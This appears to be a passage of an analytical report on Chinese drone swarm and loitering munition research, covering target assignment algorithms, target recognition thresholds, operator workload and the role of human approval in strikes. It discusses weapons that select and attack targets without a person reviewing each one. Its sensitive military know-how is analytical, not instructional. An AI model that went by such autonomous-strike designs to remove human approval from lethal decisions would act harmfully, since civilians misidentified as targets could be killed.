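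Other work on planning also assumes that the targets are known early. Dong Zhaorong and colleagues treat the choice of how many drones of each type to send as an offline problem. They write that a mixed swarm attacking several targets needs its groups set up in advance. That is difficult unless the targets are already known.

### Hunters and interceptors

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) divide up the work closer to the target in *Multi-target assignment hunting strategy of UAV swarm based on improved K-means algorithm*. The air defence school of the PLA's Air Force Engineering University is among the institutions behind the paper. Their swarm has to hunt down several targets at once. An improved K-means method splits the problem into groups with a single target each. Within each group, the software breaks the hunt into subtasks and assigns one to each drone to minimise the total time.

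The assignment with the shortest total travel time may send a drone to a position that isn't its nearest. Suppose one drone needs three minutes to reach the north side of a target and four to reach the south side, while a second drone needs four and nine. If the first drone goes north, its nearest position, the second must go south, and the total is 12 minutes. If they swap, the total is 8 minutes.

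In simulation, the method shared out the hunting tasks effectively. The targets exist before the clustering starts, and the matching rule is based on time, so the software doesn't rank the targets by importance. Neither clustering nor matching adds targets or waits for approval. *Multi-target dynamic hunting strategy based on improved K-means and auction algorithm*, a related paper with authors from two of the same universities, uses an auction and lets the targets move. This movement makes assignment harder but doesn't change which targets are on the list.

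*A Robust and Low-Load Target Assignment Method for Heterogeneous Missile Swarms* (Ji Jiahuan, Wang Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the reverse case, in which missiles cooperate to intercept a swarm of agile drones. Each missile can communicate only over a limited distance, so the software groups the missiles into clusters and assigns targets through auctions at several levels, with a procedure for settling conflicting claims. Several missiles may go after the same drone.

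The software reassigns targets only when the situation has changed markedly, which reduces radio traffic. In simulation, the missiles intercepted drones more successfully than under comparable distributed methods, and nearly as well as under a central computer. A calculation about the enemy swarm's behaviour triggers each reassignment, so a person would not need to act each time. But the algorithm treats the approaching drones as targets from the start, so a person or another system has to decide that they are hostile. In air defence that decision can cover a whole incoming group, which makes assigning targets less contentious than it would be among vehicles on a road.

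### When software sets the values

Assigning targets comes closer to selecting them when software calculates the targets' values itself. Li Yiyuan, Chen Weiyi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-UAV Cooperative Air Combat Target Assignment Method Based on VNS-IBPSO*, calculate a threat value for each enemy aircraft from data that change during the fight. The calculation includes the decision-maker's preferences. In the technique they use for this, a person ranks kinds of danger, not particular aircraft, by comparing factors in pairs, for instance whether distance matters more than speed. The software then turns the answers into weights.

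This matters most when there are more targets than drones. If an officer lists 40 vehicles and sends ten drones, at least 30 vehicles will not be attacked. The software mostly follows the officer's ranking of the vehicles if there is one. If it calculates the ranking itself, then the software, rather than a person, effectively chooses which ten to attack. It can still choose only from the officer's list, so it has less freedom than a swarm that finds its own targets.

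The way engineers divide up the problem can hide the decision to attack. *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information* splits swarm combat into assessing the situation, inferring the enemy's intent, planning the mission and deciding on manoeuvres. It has no separate stage for deciding whether to attack, and a designer could easily let a threat score determine that.

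### A target that was not on the list

A drone failure is one of several reasons a swarm may have to change its assignments in flight. The other drones can take over the failed drone's work without changing the target list, so if an officer approved the original targets, that approval still covers everything the swarm attacks. In *Autonomous Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, Jiang, Ma and Xue (2025) study drones that form coalitions to share out tasks. When one fails, the software works out which of the healthy drones should take part in the reallocation.

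Somebody has to decide whether a new target belongs on the list. In *Distributed Grouping Cooperative Dynamic Task Assignment Method of UAV Swarm*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues extended the contract net so that groups of drones could share out reconnaissance and attack tasks as conditions changed. The procedure repeats until there are no further changes. They ran separate simulations for known targets, "sudden targets" and failed drones. Whether a person had agreed to a sudden target would depend on how it entered the procedure.

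In *Dynamic Task Allocation of Multiple UAVs Based on Improved A-QCDPSO*, Zhang Jiandong, Chen Yuyang and colleagues say that most existing methods allocate tasks before the mission and that too little research deals with changes during it. Their model covers drone failures and new emergency tasks during attacks on ground targets that are all visible. The equations for sharing out the work would be the same whether a headquarters sent the new task, in which case a person would still select the target, or a drone's camera generated it.

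*Review of Dynamic Task Allocation Methods for UAV Swarms* (Peng, Wu and Xue, 2021) calls dynamic allocation against ground targets very difficult and a key to greater autonomy. In 2024, Bi and colleagues still listed finding a good reallocation in limited time after a sudden event as one of the field's problems. Both papers treat allocation mainly as a computing problem, but a swarm that computed the new assignment perfectly could still attack something nobody wanted it to attack.

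Suppose two drones are on their way to the radar and one to the truck when a camera picks up another vehicle. Recognition software labels it a missile launcher, and a table made before launch values launchers at 8 points. The best plan is now to send one drone to each target, which leaves an expected 12 points' worth of targets intact, compared with 13.5 if the drones ignore the new vehicle. One drone therefore turns away from the radar, as it would for any new object valued at more than 5 points. If the vehicle is really a bus, the swarm attacks the bus, and the radar's chance of survival doubles from 25 to 50 percent.

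The swarm may attack the bus even when the software is unsure of the label. An engineer might multiply a target's value by the software's confidence in its label. If a launcher is worth 10 and the software is 60 percent sure that the bus is one, the bus would count as 6, enough for the program to send a drone. Requiring at least 90 percent confidence would prevent that attack, so this setting in the assignment program decides what the swarm may attack.

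A designer could keep target selection with a person without a new algorithm. The software could bar attacks on any new object until an officer approved it, and assign a drone to watch it in the meantime. A bar would be safer than giving the object a value of zero, because the textbook formula includes no penalty for sending a spare drone at a worthless object. However, a real launcher might fire or drive off before the officer approved the attack.

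The arrangement also requires that the units can reach a commander. *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* deals with combat units whose command structure the enemy may have disrupted. The units form groups by clustering, then use contract nets to divide up the tasks, first among the groups and then within them. If the tasks came from a commander, the units could finish an approved plan without further orders. But the designer would have to decide whether the units should ignore a new target or attack it under a rule written before the battle.

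## Recognising targets on board loitering munitions

A swarm can follow a rule about new targets only if it can tell objects apart, such as a missile launcher and a bus. Loitering munitions do this with automatic target recognition, onboard software that detects and classifies objects in sensor data. The PLA's official dictionary of military terms already had a term for weapons with such abilities in 2011. It defines an "intelligent weapon", in a passage quoted by China Brief, as one that uses artificial intelligence to pursue, detect and destroy enemy targets autonomously, and gives intelligent ammunition and military robots as examples.

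The dictionary is good evidence of how the PLA uses the term, but it defines a category of weapon, not who may release one. The definition allows for human involvement, because the usual components it lists include systems that assist with decisions. It also assumes the targets are already known to be "enemy targets", although a person or a system must first establish that an object belongs to the enemy.

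### Tracking, finding and judging

"Autonomous targeting" can mean any of three functions:

- **Tracking:** a person marks an object on a screen, and the software keeps the munition pointed at it as both move. The person has selected the target.
- **Finding:** a person names a class of object, such as radars or tanks, and the software picks out the individual members of that class.
- **Judging:** the software decides whether an object is worth attacking, for example by ranking it against others or by checking whether an earlier strike has already destroyed it.

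Writers do not always keep these functions apart. In *Development Status and Key Technology Analysis of Loitering Munition*, Zhang Xin, Zhou Yuanyuan and colleagues (2025), writing for CETC's 28th Research Institute, call for two different things. In their passage on control, they complain that the operator has to search for a target, identify it, lock on and attack all at once. They want software to take over the flying, leaving the operator to concentrate on searching for and identifying targets. They also want operator intervention to be simple, safe and reliable.

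A page later, the paper describes an ideal munition that searches on its own, distinguishes friend from foe in real time and attacks several targets, while the swarm ranks targets by priority. The passage on control is probably about one soldier with one munition, and the later passage is about swarms. Quoting only one of them would misrepresent the human role.

### From picture to label

Writing about missiles in swarms, Li and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences divide recognition into two stages. The weapon's sensor must first produce a usable image, and software then detects and identifies what is in it. Older software measures how closely the image matches a known pattern and accepts matches above a threshold. This method is quick but adapts poorly to new conditions. Newer software uses deep learning, in which it learns from many example images.

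A typical newer program draws a box around each object it may have found and gives it a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It then discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold. *A Generative Adversarial Network-Based Method for Intelligent Detection of Military Targets* (Li, Tang and Shi, 2026) describes a system whose final output is a category, a location and an alarm. None of these is a decision to attack, though a designer could make the alarm trigger an attack directly.

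Labels with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times out of ten. The software learned its scoring from its training pictures, and it can give a wrong label a high score when it is shown a landscape or a vehicle that those pictures did not include.

The choice of threshold matters most when a swarm searches a wide area. This table uses invented numbers for a region with ten missile launchers and 20,000 other vehicles. The last column assumes that a person spends 15 seconds on each alarm.

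| Threshold | Launchers found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are launchers | Time to check every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 200 | 4% | 52 minutes |
| 0.9 | 7 | 20 | 26% | 7 minutes |
| 0.99 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 1.5 minutes |

At a threshold of 0.5, the software mistakes only one in a hundred ordinary vehicles for a launcher, but ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers by 2,000 to one, so 200 of its 209 alarms are false. At a threshold of 0.99, two in three alarms are correct, but the swarm misses six of the ten launchers.

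The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person looks at every picture, 0.5 may be a sensible setting, since it finds nearly all the launchers and takes the operator less than an hour. If the munition dives as soon as the alarm sounds, the same setting would be disastrous. An engineer who puts software designed to alert an operator in a weapon that attacks by itself would therefore have to choose the threshold again.

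The officer who draws the search area also affects the number of mistakes. In a smaller area with the same ten launchers but only 2,000 other vehicles, the swarm would still find nine launchers at a threshold of 0.5 and would raise 20 false alarms, the same number as in the larger area at 0.9.

### What the test scores measure

Li, Tang and Shi, who work at a civilian college in Nanjing, studied the recognition of military targets in general, not loitering munitions specifically. Their software is designed to detect tanks, armoured vehicles, ships and aircraft. Real pictures of such targets are scarce, so they added artificial ones generated by another program.

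They report a precision of 91.2 percent (the share of the software's detections that were correct) and a recall of 88.9 percent (the share of real targets that it found). Mean average precision, which combines the two measures, was 92.7 percent when the box the software drew around a target had to overlap the true box by at least half. It fell to 61.8 percent when they averaged it over stricter overlap requirements, so the software was much better at noticing targets than at outlining them exactly.

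The precision figure would not hold in a wide search. In the invented region, software that finds 90 percent of the launchers and rarely mistakes other vehicles for them still has a precision of only 4 percent. Precision depends on how common the targets are, and they are usually far more common in test pictures than along a real road.

The four categories also limit what the score can show. The software has no category for buses or ambulances, so it can only ignore or mislabel them. Even a correct label may not distinguish a military target from a civilian one, since "ship" covers both frigates and ferries.

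Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and colleagues (2026), in *MFA-Net*, deal more directly with an enemy who tries to deceive the software. They study how anti-ship missiles recognise targets, and they name convincing decoys and fragile algorithms among the main problems. Their software combines radar, infrared and the signals a ship gives off, and they trained it to withstand deliberate interference. It scored 0.8531 on an index that combines accuracy, resistance to interference and speed, well above the models they compared it with. This does not mean that the missile picks the right ship 85 percent of the time.

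Decoys, bad weather and terrain could all lower such scores in war. *Interference management for UAV swarms* (Zhao Liangjin, Tong Haonan and colleagues, 2025) links false targets to more misjudgements, bad weather to poorer images, and terrain that blocks the view to a greater chance of losing the target. Recognition of camouflaged targets needs a separate test. CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute has claimed that its swarms can see through camouflage, but a high score on clear pictures of tanks would not support that claim.

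If ten munitions carry the same software and see the same mock-up from similar angles, they may all make the same mistake. Their agreement would add little to the judgement of a single munition, even though it would look like confirmation to an officer.

Civilians are the hardest omission to correct, because an image often lacks the information needed to recognise them. An army truck and a civilian truck of the same model may look identical from above. Zhang Xin and colleagues write that loitering munitions in cities can use radar to locate targets inside buildings with a resolution of 0.3 metres, but this figure only measures how finely the radar can separate objects, and doesn't show that it can tell a soldier from a civilian.

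### Weak computers, poor links and complex scenes

The most recent Chinese overview of the field is *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems*, a July 2026 review by Zou Ruping, Chang Guannan and colleagues. Zou works at a control technology institute in Xi'an, and most of the co-authors are at universities. Zou and colleagues describe loitering munition swarms as a disruptive force that the major military powers are competing to develop. They write that complex scenes, weak onboard computing and poor links make the technology difficult in real combat.

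Targets are harder to recognise in a complex scene, which contains more objects that resemble a target and more that hide one. Li and colleagues of the Academy of Military Sciences write that low-cost swarms make this worse, because cheap sensors take poorer pictures and the software has to compensate. That software needs training data, which the military often lacks. Li and colleagues point out that civilian image recognition advanced quickly thanks to huge collections of pictures, while for some military targets there are no usable pictures. They propose filling the gap with realistic simulations, but a program trained this way can also learn the simulation's mistakes.

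Limited computing power may be the easiest of the three problems to solve, at least for simple tasks. Li, Tang and Shi's software processed 106 pictures a second on a small Nvidia computer designed to go inside machines. However, it looked for only four kinds of target, and a munition in a swarm must also navigate, communicate and coordinate with others.

Li and colleagues note that limited bandwidth makes it hard to send detailed images from a missile. A person who has to confirm a target may therefore see a worse picture than the one the software used, and might approve the attack mainly because the software had already labelled the blurred object. This would satisfy a rule that requires human confirmation, but the person would have added little to the decision.

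Zou and colleagues' abstract treats decision-making together with mission planning and does not mention operator confirmation. An earlier survey by several of the same researchers, *Overview of research on intelligent swarm munitions* by Chang, Fu and colleagues (2025), divides the field into perception, positioning, task allocation and path planning, with no separate category for permission to attack. As with the papers on target assignment, these omissions are weak evidence of what the engineers want, and the two reviews are not independent because they share authors.

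The PLA also researches target recognition itself. *Target detection based on multi-source information fusion from the perspective of drones* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes combining information from several sources to improve detection in complex environments. The team includes researchers from PLA Unit 32398 and the Army Engineering University. Better detection would help an operator who selects targets as much as a munition that finds its own, so the research is compatible with either.

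### Deciding whether to hit a vehicle again

Researchers at NUDT have simulated loitering munitions that make limited judgements about targets as well as finding them. In *Autonomous Attack Decision-making of Missile Swarm on Ground Targets* (2024), Xu Yibo, Yan Jiarun and colleagues simulated attacks on heavily defended moving targets without any communication. Each munition recognises the target and estimates how badly earlier strikes have damaged it. As it closes in, it reassesses the damage, decides whether to continue and aims first at important parts that are still intact.

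In the simulation, the munitions completely destroyed the moving targets and wasted fewer weapons. A related paper, *Ground Target Recognition and Damage Assessment of Patrol Missiles* by Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), combined infrared and ordinary colour images. It reports assessing damage 19 percent more accurately than a traditional method and 10.3 percent more accurately than an older learning method. These results also come from simulation, and they don't measure how often the software attacks the wrong vehicle.

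Without a link to the munitions, a person could influence these attacks only before launch. The software decides only whether a particular tank needs another hit, not whether tanks are worth attacking.

That decision can prevent an unnecessary attack or lead to one. Software that rates damage may classify a vehicle as still working and continue the attack, even if the crew has climbed out to surrender. A person looking at the same picture might notice the crew and stop.

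### What the makers say about the operator

Some Chinese loitering munitions are already in service, unlike the swarm systems CETC has demonstrated. Zhang Xin and colleagues write that the PLA's ground forces have the CH-901 and the FH-901 and that China has exported both. The CH-901 can fly for up to two hours, and the FH-901 carries a 3.5-kilogram warhead. Zhang and colleagues also name the Lanlu-30, which a single soldier can carry, and the Feidao series, which can launch dozens of munitions at once.

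The paper does not explain, for each model, who selects the target. Its table of specifications describes the Feidao-5's guidance as "multi-mode composite", meaning that it combines several guidance methods. The same column lists AI recognition for the Russian KUB-BLA. The table gives no evidence that the Feidao-5 has such software, but it does not prove that the software is absent.

Their most dramatic claim, also about foreign weapons, is that the newest generation of loitering munitions can recognise a target, assess the threat and decide to attack within milliseconds. Their examples are the KUB-BLA and the Turkish Kargu. Elsewhere they are much less confident, writing that software still has limited ability to make decisions in complex environments and that in most cases an operator has to step in.

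This is one of the clearest statements from the Chinese defence industry about current practice, although it concerns loitering munitions in general. Zhang Xin and colleagues treat the operator's involvement as one of the technology's bottlenecks rather than as a safeguard, on the grounds that a "human in the loop" prevents the use of large swarms and wastes the advantage of numbers.

At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, Norinco showed a video about its Intelligent Precision Strike System, which the PLA had used in an exercise. According to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*, the system sends out drones, tracks targets, plans strikes and distributes the information needed to fire. The video presented almost all of these steps as autonomous, but not the command to fire.

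In this arrangement, a person still gives authorisation, but the software does much of the work of finding and judging targets. An officer who sees only the targets in the software's plan can reject one, but may never learn about a better option it left out. Defense One does not make clear whether the officer gives a separate order for each target or one for the whole plan.

The Global Times had described the munition in CETC's 2020 launcher test similarly, as diving when it receives the order. Loitering munitions suit this arrangement well because they can stay in the air until the order comes. The Feidao-5 can fly for 55 minutes, long enough for its operator to have it circle and take a second look.

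## How many drones one person can command, and by what means

Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one person can control more than 200 drones. An operator would need 50 minutes to look through the cameras of 200 drones for 15 seconds each.

### The January 2026 broadcast

The claim comes from a defence news programme about tests at NUDT, shown on the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV). Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, date the programme to 20 January. The South China Morning Post reported on it that Friday, and NDTV, an Indian news channel, carried a syndicated summary of the Post's article.

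Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at NUDT's school of intelligent science, told CCTV that every drone carries "an intelligent algorithm" and that the drones become a swarm through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". Xiang also described software that resists jamming. According to CCTV, the swarm gained its abilities through long training in simulators and real flights. A new control module lets drones launched from the Swarm I vehicle divide the work, so that some scout, some jam or act as decoys, and others attack. The film showed researchers watching the live status of several drones on a screen.

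CCTV said each drone could switch between scouting, distracting the enemy and striking, so an operator would not have to decide before launch which drones would attack. NDTV does not report whether the drones also negotiated over what counted as a target.

The 200 drones may not all have flown. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, writes that the footage showed one operator directing 200 drones. But NDTV quotes CCTV on what a single person "can control", and mentions only "multiple drones" when describing the footage. The figure could be a capacity, like the 200 drones that CETC's launcher could hold in 2020 and 2021.

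The account also does not mention live targets or approval of a strike. There may have been no strike to approve, because a test of flying and task-sharing does not need weapons.

Launching 200 drones takes more people than the one who commands them. A Swarm I truck reportedly holds 48 drones, so 200 would require five trucks, and someone has to drive each truck and load its tubes. The people in the film were researchers, although English-language reports usually describe a single soldier.

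DroneXL interprets the claim as one person setting objectives and monitoring progress while software controls flight paths, avoids collisions and divides up the tasks. This is a sensible inference from how such systems usually work. It also points out that nobody could take control of 200 flight paths if the software failed, and says the test almost certainly took place in clear weather over terrain that NUDT had already mapped.

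### How many robots one person can look after

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use it as a measure of how much attention robots demand. The standard estimate needs two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably by itself, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to instruct it:

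number of robots = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to five other drones for 20 seconds each, so one person can handle at most six drones without making any of them wait.

An operator who gives each drone 10 seconds of attention at a time could manage 200 if each could then be left alone for 1,990 seconds, or about 33 minutes. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 55 kilometres in that time. A Feidao-5, which can fly for 55 minutes, would get the operator's attention once or perhaps twice per flight. If the drones could be left alone for only 100 seconds, as in the first example, an operator managing 200 would have half a second for each.

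The simple estimate is probably too generous, because it assumes that the operator is always ready when a drone needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue that the estimate should include the time drones spend waiting, since long waits can make the whole system fail. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help.

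Automation helps an operator with the queue more than it helps them notice when a vehicle needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell studied "management by exception", in which the software acts on its own and the person steps in only when necessary. Even in this highly automated system, delays in noticing cut the number of vehicles an operator could manage by 36 percent. The same cut would reduce the six drones in the example to fewer than four. A human on the loop works in much the same way, so the finding gives reason to doubt that one supervisor could catch a swarm's mistakes.

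The estimate may also start from the wrong quantity. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time. Its co-authors include Goodrich, who helped introduce the original measures. In practice, reported figures range from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots. These findings do not rule out one person commanding 200 drones, but they make it very unlikely that the person attends to them one by one.

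### What the software takes over

A drone's neglect time can vary. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) relates an operator's capacity to both the robot's autonomy and the design of the interface. Neglect time also depends on the decision the operator has to make. An operator may safely ignore a drone for half an hour while it cruises over the sea, but not for five seconds while it dives at a vehicle that may be a bus.

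An engineer can lengthen neglect time by automating either the flying or the choice of target. Both raise the estimate of how many drones one person can command, so a high estimate does not show which task the engineer automated.

The pilot of a small attack quadcopter, for example, normally steers it through its camera until it hits something, which leaves no time for a second drone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes a vision module with "autonomous target recognition" that a small Chinese company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, offers for such quadcopters. If the module only follows a target that the pilot has marked, the pilot can then turn to the next drone. If it finds targets by itself, the pilot saves still more time but no longer chooses the individual target.

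### Commanding groups

A ratio of one person to 200 drones makes sense if the person gives tasks to groups. Suppose the drones form five groups of 40, and each group can operate alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of the person's attention. By the standard estimate, one person can manage (4 ÷ 1) + 1 = 5 groups, which is all 200 drones. The person could still manage five groups if each had 400 drones, as long as the larger groups needed no more attention.

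Unlike a single drone, a swarm needs time after an order for its members to agree on a new heading or formation. If the operator sends another order too soon, the swarm may never settle, or may split into separate groups, so leaving it alone for a while can improve its performance. This makes it hard for a supervisor who sees the swarm heading for a decoy to decide whether to intervene at once or wait for it to settle.

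Scale does not prevent a person from choosing the targets, because one target can absorb many drones. In the NUDT-led study of combat trials, planners sent 39 attack drones against a command post, a base and a warehouse. If each decision takes 15 seconds, the person's workload depends on what they approve:

| What the person approves | Decisions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The attack as a whole | 1 | 15 seconds |
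| Each target | 3 | 45 seconds |
| Each drone's attack | 39 | almost 10 minutes |

An officer could approve the three targets just as quickly if the swarm had 200 drones. Approval becomes difficult when a swarm searches for its own targets and finds many at once. If 20 drones each report a possible target within the same few seconds, and one person takes 15 seconds to judge each report, the last one waits 4 minutes and 45 seconds. A truck at 50 km/h drives about four kilometres in that time.

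Five people could do the same work in one minute. Four of them might only look at pictures of possible targets, in which case it would still be true that one person controls 200 drones. But the extra staff would undo some of the saving that makes swarms attractive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects greater autonomy to let the PLA fly more drones without adding people or training, and perhaps while reducing both.

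### The ratios in Chinese sources

The published ratios range from one operator for six munitions to one for more than 200 drones. The lowest is from the American MSET project, which Li and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences described in 2024. State television reported the highest, for NUDT, in 2026, as well as a ratio of one operator to 96 drones for CETC's Atlas.

The Atlas figure of 96 drones seems to reflect launcher capacity rather than a measured limit of human attention, since two trucks carry exactly 96 drones. Neither CCTV+ nor EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) reports a trial that gave operators more and more drones until they began to miss things, which would be needed to find that limit.

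In September 2026, as Liang reported, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. The institute proposed judging a swarm by how well it survives, understands its surroundings, plans, carries out its mission and learns. These criteria don't include the operator's workload or the ability to stop an attack.

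The institute considers formation changes, route planning and task allocation fully mastered for large fixed-wing swarms, but says tactical innovation and adapting to an opponent are still being studied. A person is therefore likely to be most useful when the enemy does something new. That is also when the single operator will be busiest, because many drones may need new instructions at once.

The ratio of drones to operators in ordinary PLA units is harder to establish. Morris and colleagues report that on 4 January 2026 CCTV showed a navy unit defending ships against several attack drones flown by an opposing force. They see the exercise as part of a shift from occasional drone events to regular annual training. They do not say how many people flew the drones, and they do not describe the drones as a swarm.

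### Maps, menus and pictures

CETC's Swarm II video, shown at Zhuhai in 2024, gives the clearest view of a Chinese operator's controls. The operator can launch a search by dozens of drones by setting only the area, number of drones, formation and task. None of these settings lets the operator select a particular object in the area.

The screen in NUDT's film had a different purpose. A display of drone status can help a person notice that a drone has dropped out or changed roles, but the person needs a picture of a vehicle to judge whether it is a missile launcher.

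A touch screen with live video works well for choosing a target, because an operator can mark a vehicle with one tap. CETC's 2020 test had both. One person might be able to watch every camera feed from the 11 drones visible in the film of the test. With 200 drones, software would have to select which feeds to show and could leave out a target, as Norinco's planning software can.

### Speech and language models

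Speech is attractive when the commander's hands are busy, most obviously in a cockpit. In *2025年无人机热点回眸*, a review of the previous year's drone research, Duan, Mei and colleagues (2026) mention the first public formation flight of China's GJ-11 stealth drone with a J-20 fighter. They regard the flight as a test of whether crewed and uncrewed aircraft can scout and strike together against strong opposition, but do not explain how the pilot gave the drone instructions. They also cite a 2025 paper by Huo and Duan on moving control between a person and a swarm in such a team, but that paper is about control of the formation.

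The simplest speech system recognises only a fixed list of phrases. A large language model can turn an ordinary sentence into a plan with an area, a time and a number of drones. Duan and colleagues warn against connecting such a model directly to the flight controls, because it may respond too slowly or hallucinate, meaning that it produces something plausible but false. Duan's co-authors include researchers from NUDT's school of intelligent science, where Xiang works, and from CETC, so researchers at institutions behind both of the 2026 demonstrations know about the problem.

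Engineers have responded by giving the model a limited job inside a larger system. In one study the review describes, Zhou and co-authors scheduled deliveries by several drones and a ground vehicle. They gave the model the objective, the constraints and a code template, and its output guided a second program that learned by trial and error. A delay of a few seconds does little harm in this kind of planning, and people can check the schedule before take-off.

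Cai and co-authors came closer to letting a person tell drones what to look for. Their system searches for an object that matches a description in words. It combines image recognition, logical reasoning and a running estimate of where things are, then plans a route. In simulated city searches, it was better at recognising objects and planning than the existing systems they compared it with.

Other research uses language models without any spoken command. Li and co-authors used one to search for good drone positions and radio power settings, a mathematical problem. A report that a Chinese swarm "uses a large language model" therefore does not necessarily mean that an officer talks to it.

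Duan and colleagues do not report how often these systems misinterpreted an operator or how long they took to respond. Even a system that interpreted 98 percent of orders correctly would have a 64 percent chance of misinterpreting at least one order in a series of 50.

Some orders are ambiguous. Suppose an officer says, "Attack the radar near the bridge", and there are two radars, one of them beside a school. A cautious system would mark both on a map and have the officer choose. A system that picked one without telling the officer would have selected the target itself, even though the order sounded specific. The same could happen if the system filled in a missing coordinate with a made-up one. A checking program can easily reject coordinates outside the permitted area, but it may accept wrong ones inside it.

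The system could solve much of this by showing the chosen radar on a map and waiting for the operator to tap. The tap would approve the target, and the spoken sentence would only be a quick way to reach that step.

### Gestures and brain signals

A soldier on foot could direct drones by gesture without looking down at a tablet. A camera or sensors worn on the arm usually detect the movement, and software compares it with a list of known gestures, such as one for spreading out and one for landing. The list has to stay short because similar gestures are easy to confuse, and the system must also ignore ordinary arm movements.

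One common method of brain control uses a screen with several squares that flicker at different rates. When a person looks at one of them, electrical activity at the back of the head begins to follow its rate, and electrodes on the scalp detect this. The software can then identify which square the person is watching, but not an intention to attack a particular vehicle. Recording for longer can usually improve accuracy, but it makes every command slower.

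The review by Duan and colleagues covers planning, networking, sensing and language models, but has no section on either method. This suggests that both are minor topics in Chinese drone research, though a review of a single year is weak evidence.

A small set of commands can still pick out a target, but slowly. Suppose a brain interface offers four options, takes four seconds to read each selection and is right 90 percent of the time. An operator looking for one vehicle out of 40 on a map would need three selections, each narrowing the search to about a quarter of the vehicles left. That would take 12 seconds, and because the software has to read all three selections correctly, about 27 percent of attempts would end on the wrong vehicle.

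The designer could add a fourth step, in which the screen shows the vehicle and the operator confirms or rejects it. If the software misreads a "no" as a "yes" one time in ten, about 3 percent of attempts would still approve the wrong vehicle. The whole procedure takes 16 seconds, while a tap on a touch screen takes about one.

One person could steer a very large formation with four commands ("spread out", "close up", "left" and "right") because every drone can respond to the same signal. None of these commands refers to a target, so a demonstration would be evidence only about steering the drones.

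The meaning of an "attack" gesture would depend on what the person could see. If the screen showed one identified vehicle, the gesture would approve an attack on that vehicle. If it showed only a swarm above an area, the gesture would release the swarm and let its software choose which vehicles to hit.

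## How much of target selection the writings leave to a person

In 2018 Li Jiafu expected autonomous swarms to become the main form of drone warfare and described three positions a person can have in it. In the loop, a person flies the drones by remote control. On the loop, the drones follow preset instructions, but a person has to step in for a strike. Outside the loop, the drones act on their own understanding of the commander's intent.

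Li defines "in the loop" more narrowly than Western writers usually do, and "on the loop" more strictly. If a drone flies itself but needs a person's permission for every attack, most Western writers would say the person is in the loop, but Li would say the person is on the loop. Western writers usually reserve "on the loop" for a weapon that attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls "operator-supervised".

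A veto and Li's rule lead to different outcomes when the supervisor does nothing. If a drone's software labels a vehicle as a missile launcher while the supervisor is looking at another screen, a drone subject only to a veto attacks, while under Li's rule it keeps circling and a real launcher may get away. Whether the supervisor's silence counts as permission matters a good deal, given the delays in noticing that Cummings and Mitchell measured.

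How strict Li's rule is depends on what "step in" means, though. The phrase covers both an operator who studies one vehicle and approves one dive and an operator who presses a button that releases 48 drones.

In 2023, Hua Ji divided human control into three stages. The term suggests progress from one stage to the next, whereas a commander could choose among Li's categories for each mission. If human approval of strikes belongs to one of the stages, it may last only until the technology improves.

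PLA writers also use the term "command by intervention", which means that unmanned systems carry on with their task and a commander steps in only when needed. During flight and search, this means the commander doesn't have to approve every turn. For attacks, the term could mean either that the drones must wait for an officer's approval before a strike, as Li requires, or that they strike unless the officer notices a mistake, which leaves the officer only a veto. A swarm could also require approval for strikes but not for flight, so an author who recommends command by intervention may still want a person to approve attacks.

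### The evidence on autonomous strikes

Most of the swarm concepts Chen and Stewart found in their April 2025 study put a person on the loop. Their Chinese sources stressed autonomy only for non-lethal functions, and no swarm study they found described an autonomous strike.

A 2023 PLA Daily article on teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles fits this pattern. It calls for the uncrewed vehicles to hold formation and avoid threats automatically, and to carry out orders from the crewed ones with relative autonomy. It also criticizes their present autonomy as low. Neither of the automatic tasks involves choosing a target, although one of the orders could be to attack.

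Chen and Stewart caution that some of the texts they studied are old and that all are unclassified. The older texts probably make the PLA look more cautious than it is now. When software could barely tell a launcher from a bus, authors would have kept a person in charge of strikes for practical reasons, whatever they thought about the principle. Classified orders may require more human approval than the journals do, or they may allow strikes that no officer would describe in public. The study is therefore good evidence of what PLA authors chose to publish, but much weaker evidence of what a brigade would do in a war.

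*Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024) is one exception, as it describes autonomous strikes. It appeared in *People's Navy*, the Chinese navy's official newspaper, in a series meant to teach naval personnel about intelligentized warfare, and the US Naval War College published a translation in April 2024. Zhao and Su expect intelligent unmanned systems to scout, identify, decide and act without control from the rear, using "operational authority given beforehand". They argue that high-value targets appear suddenly and that waiting for an order would waste the opportunity. They propose a drone that cruises over an important area for a long time and attacks such targets as it finds them.

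A person still has to grant the authority and choose the area, but in this arrangement nobody looks at the particular target before the attack. In a less permissive passage of the article, tiny drones dropped deep in enemy territory compare what they sense with stored data and approach "the intended target", which suggests that a person picked it beforehand.

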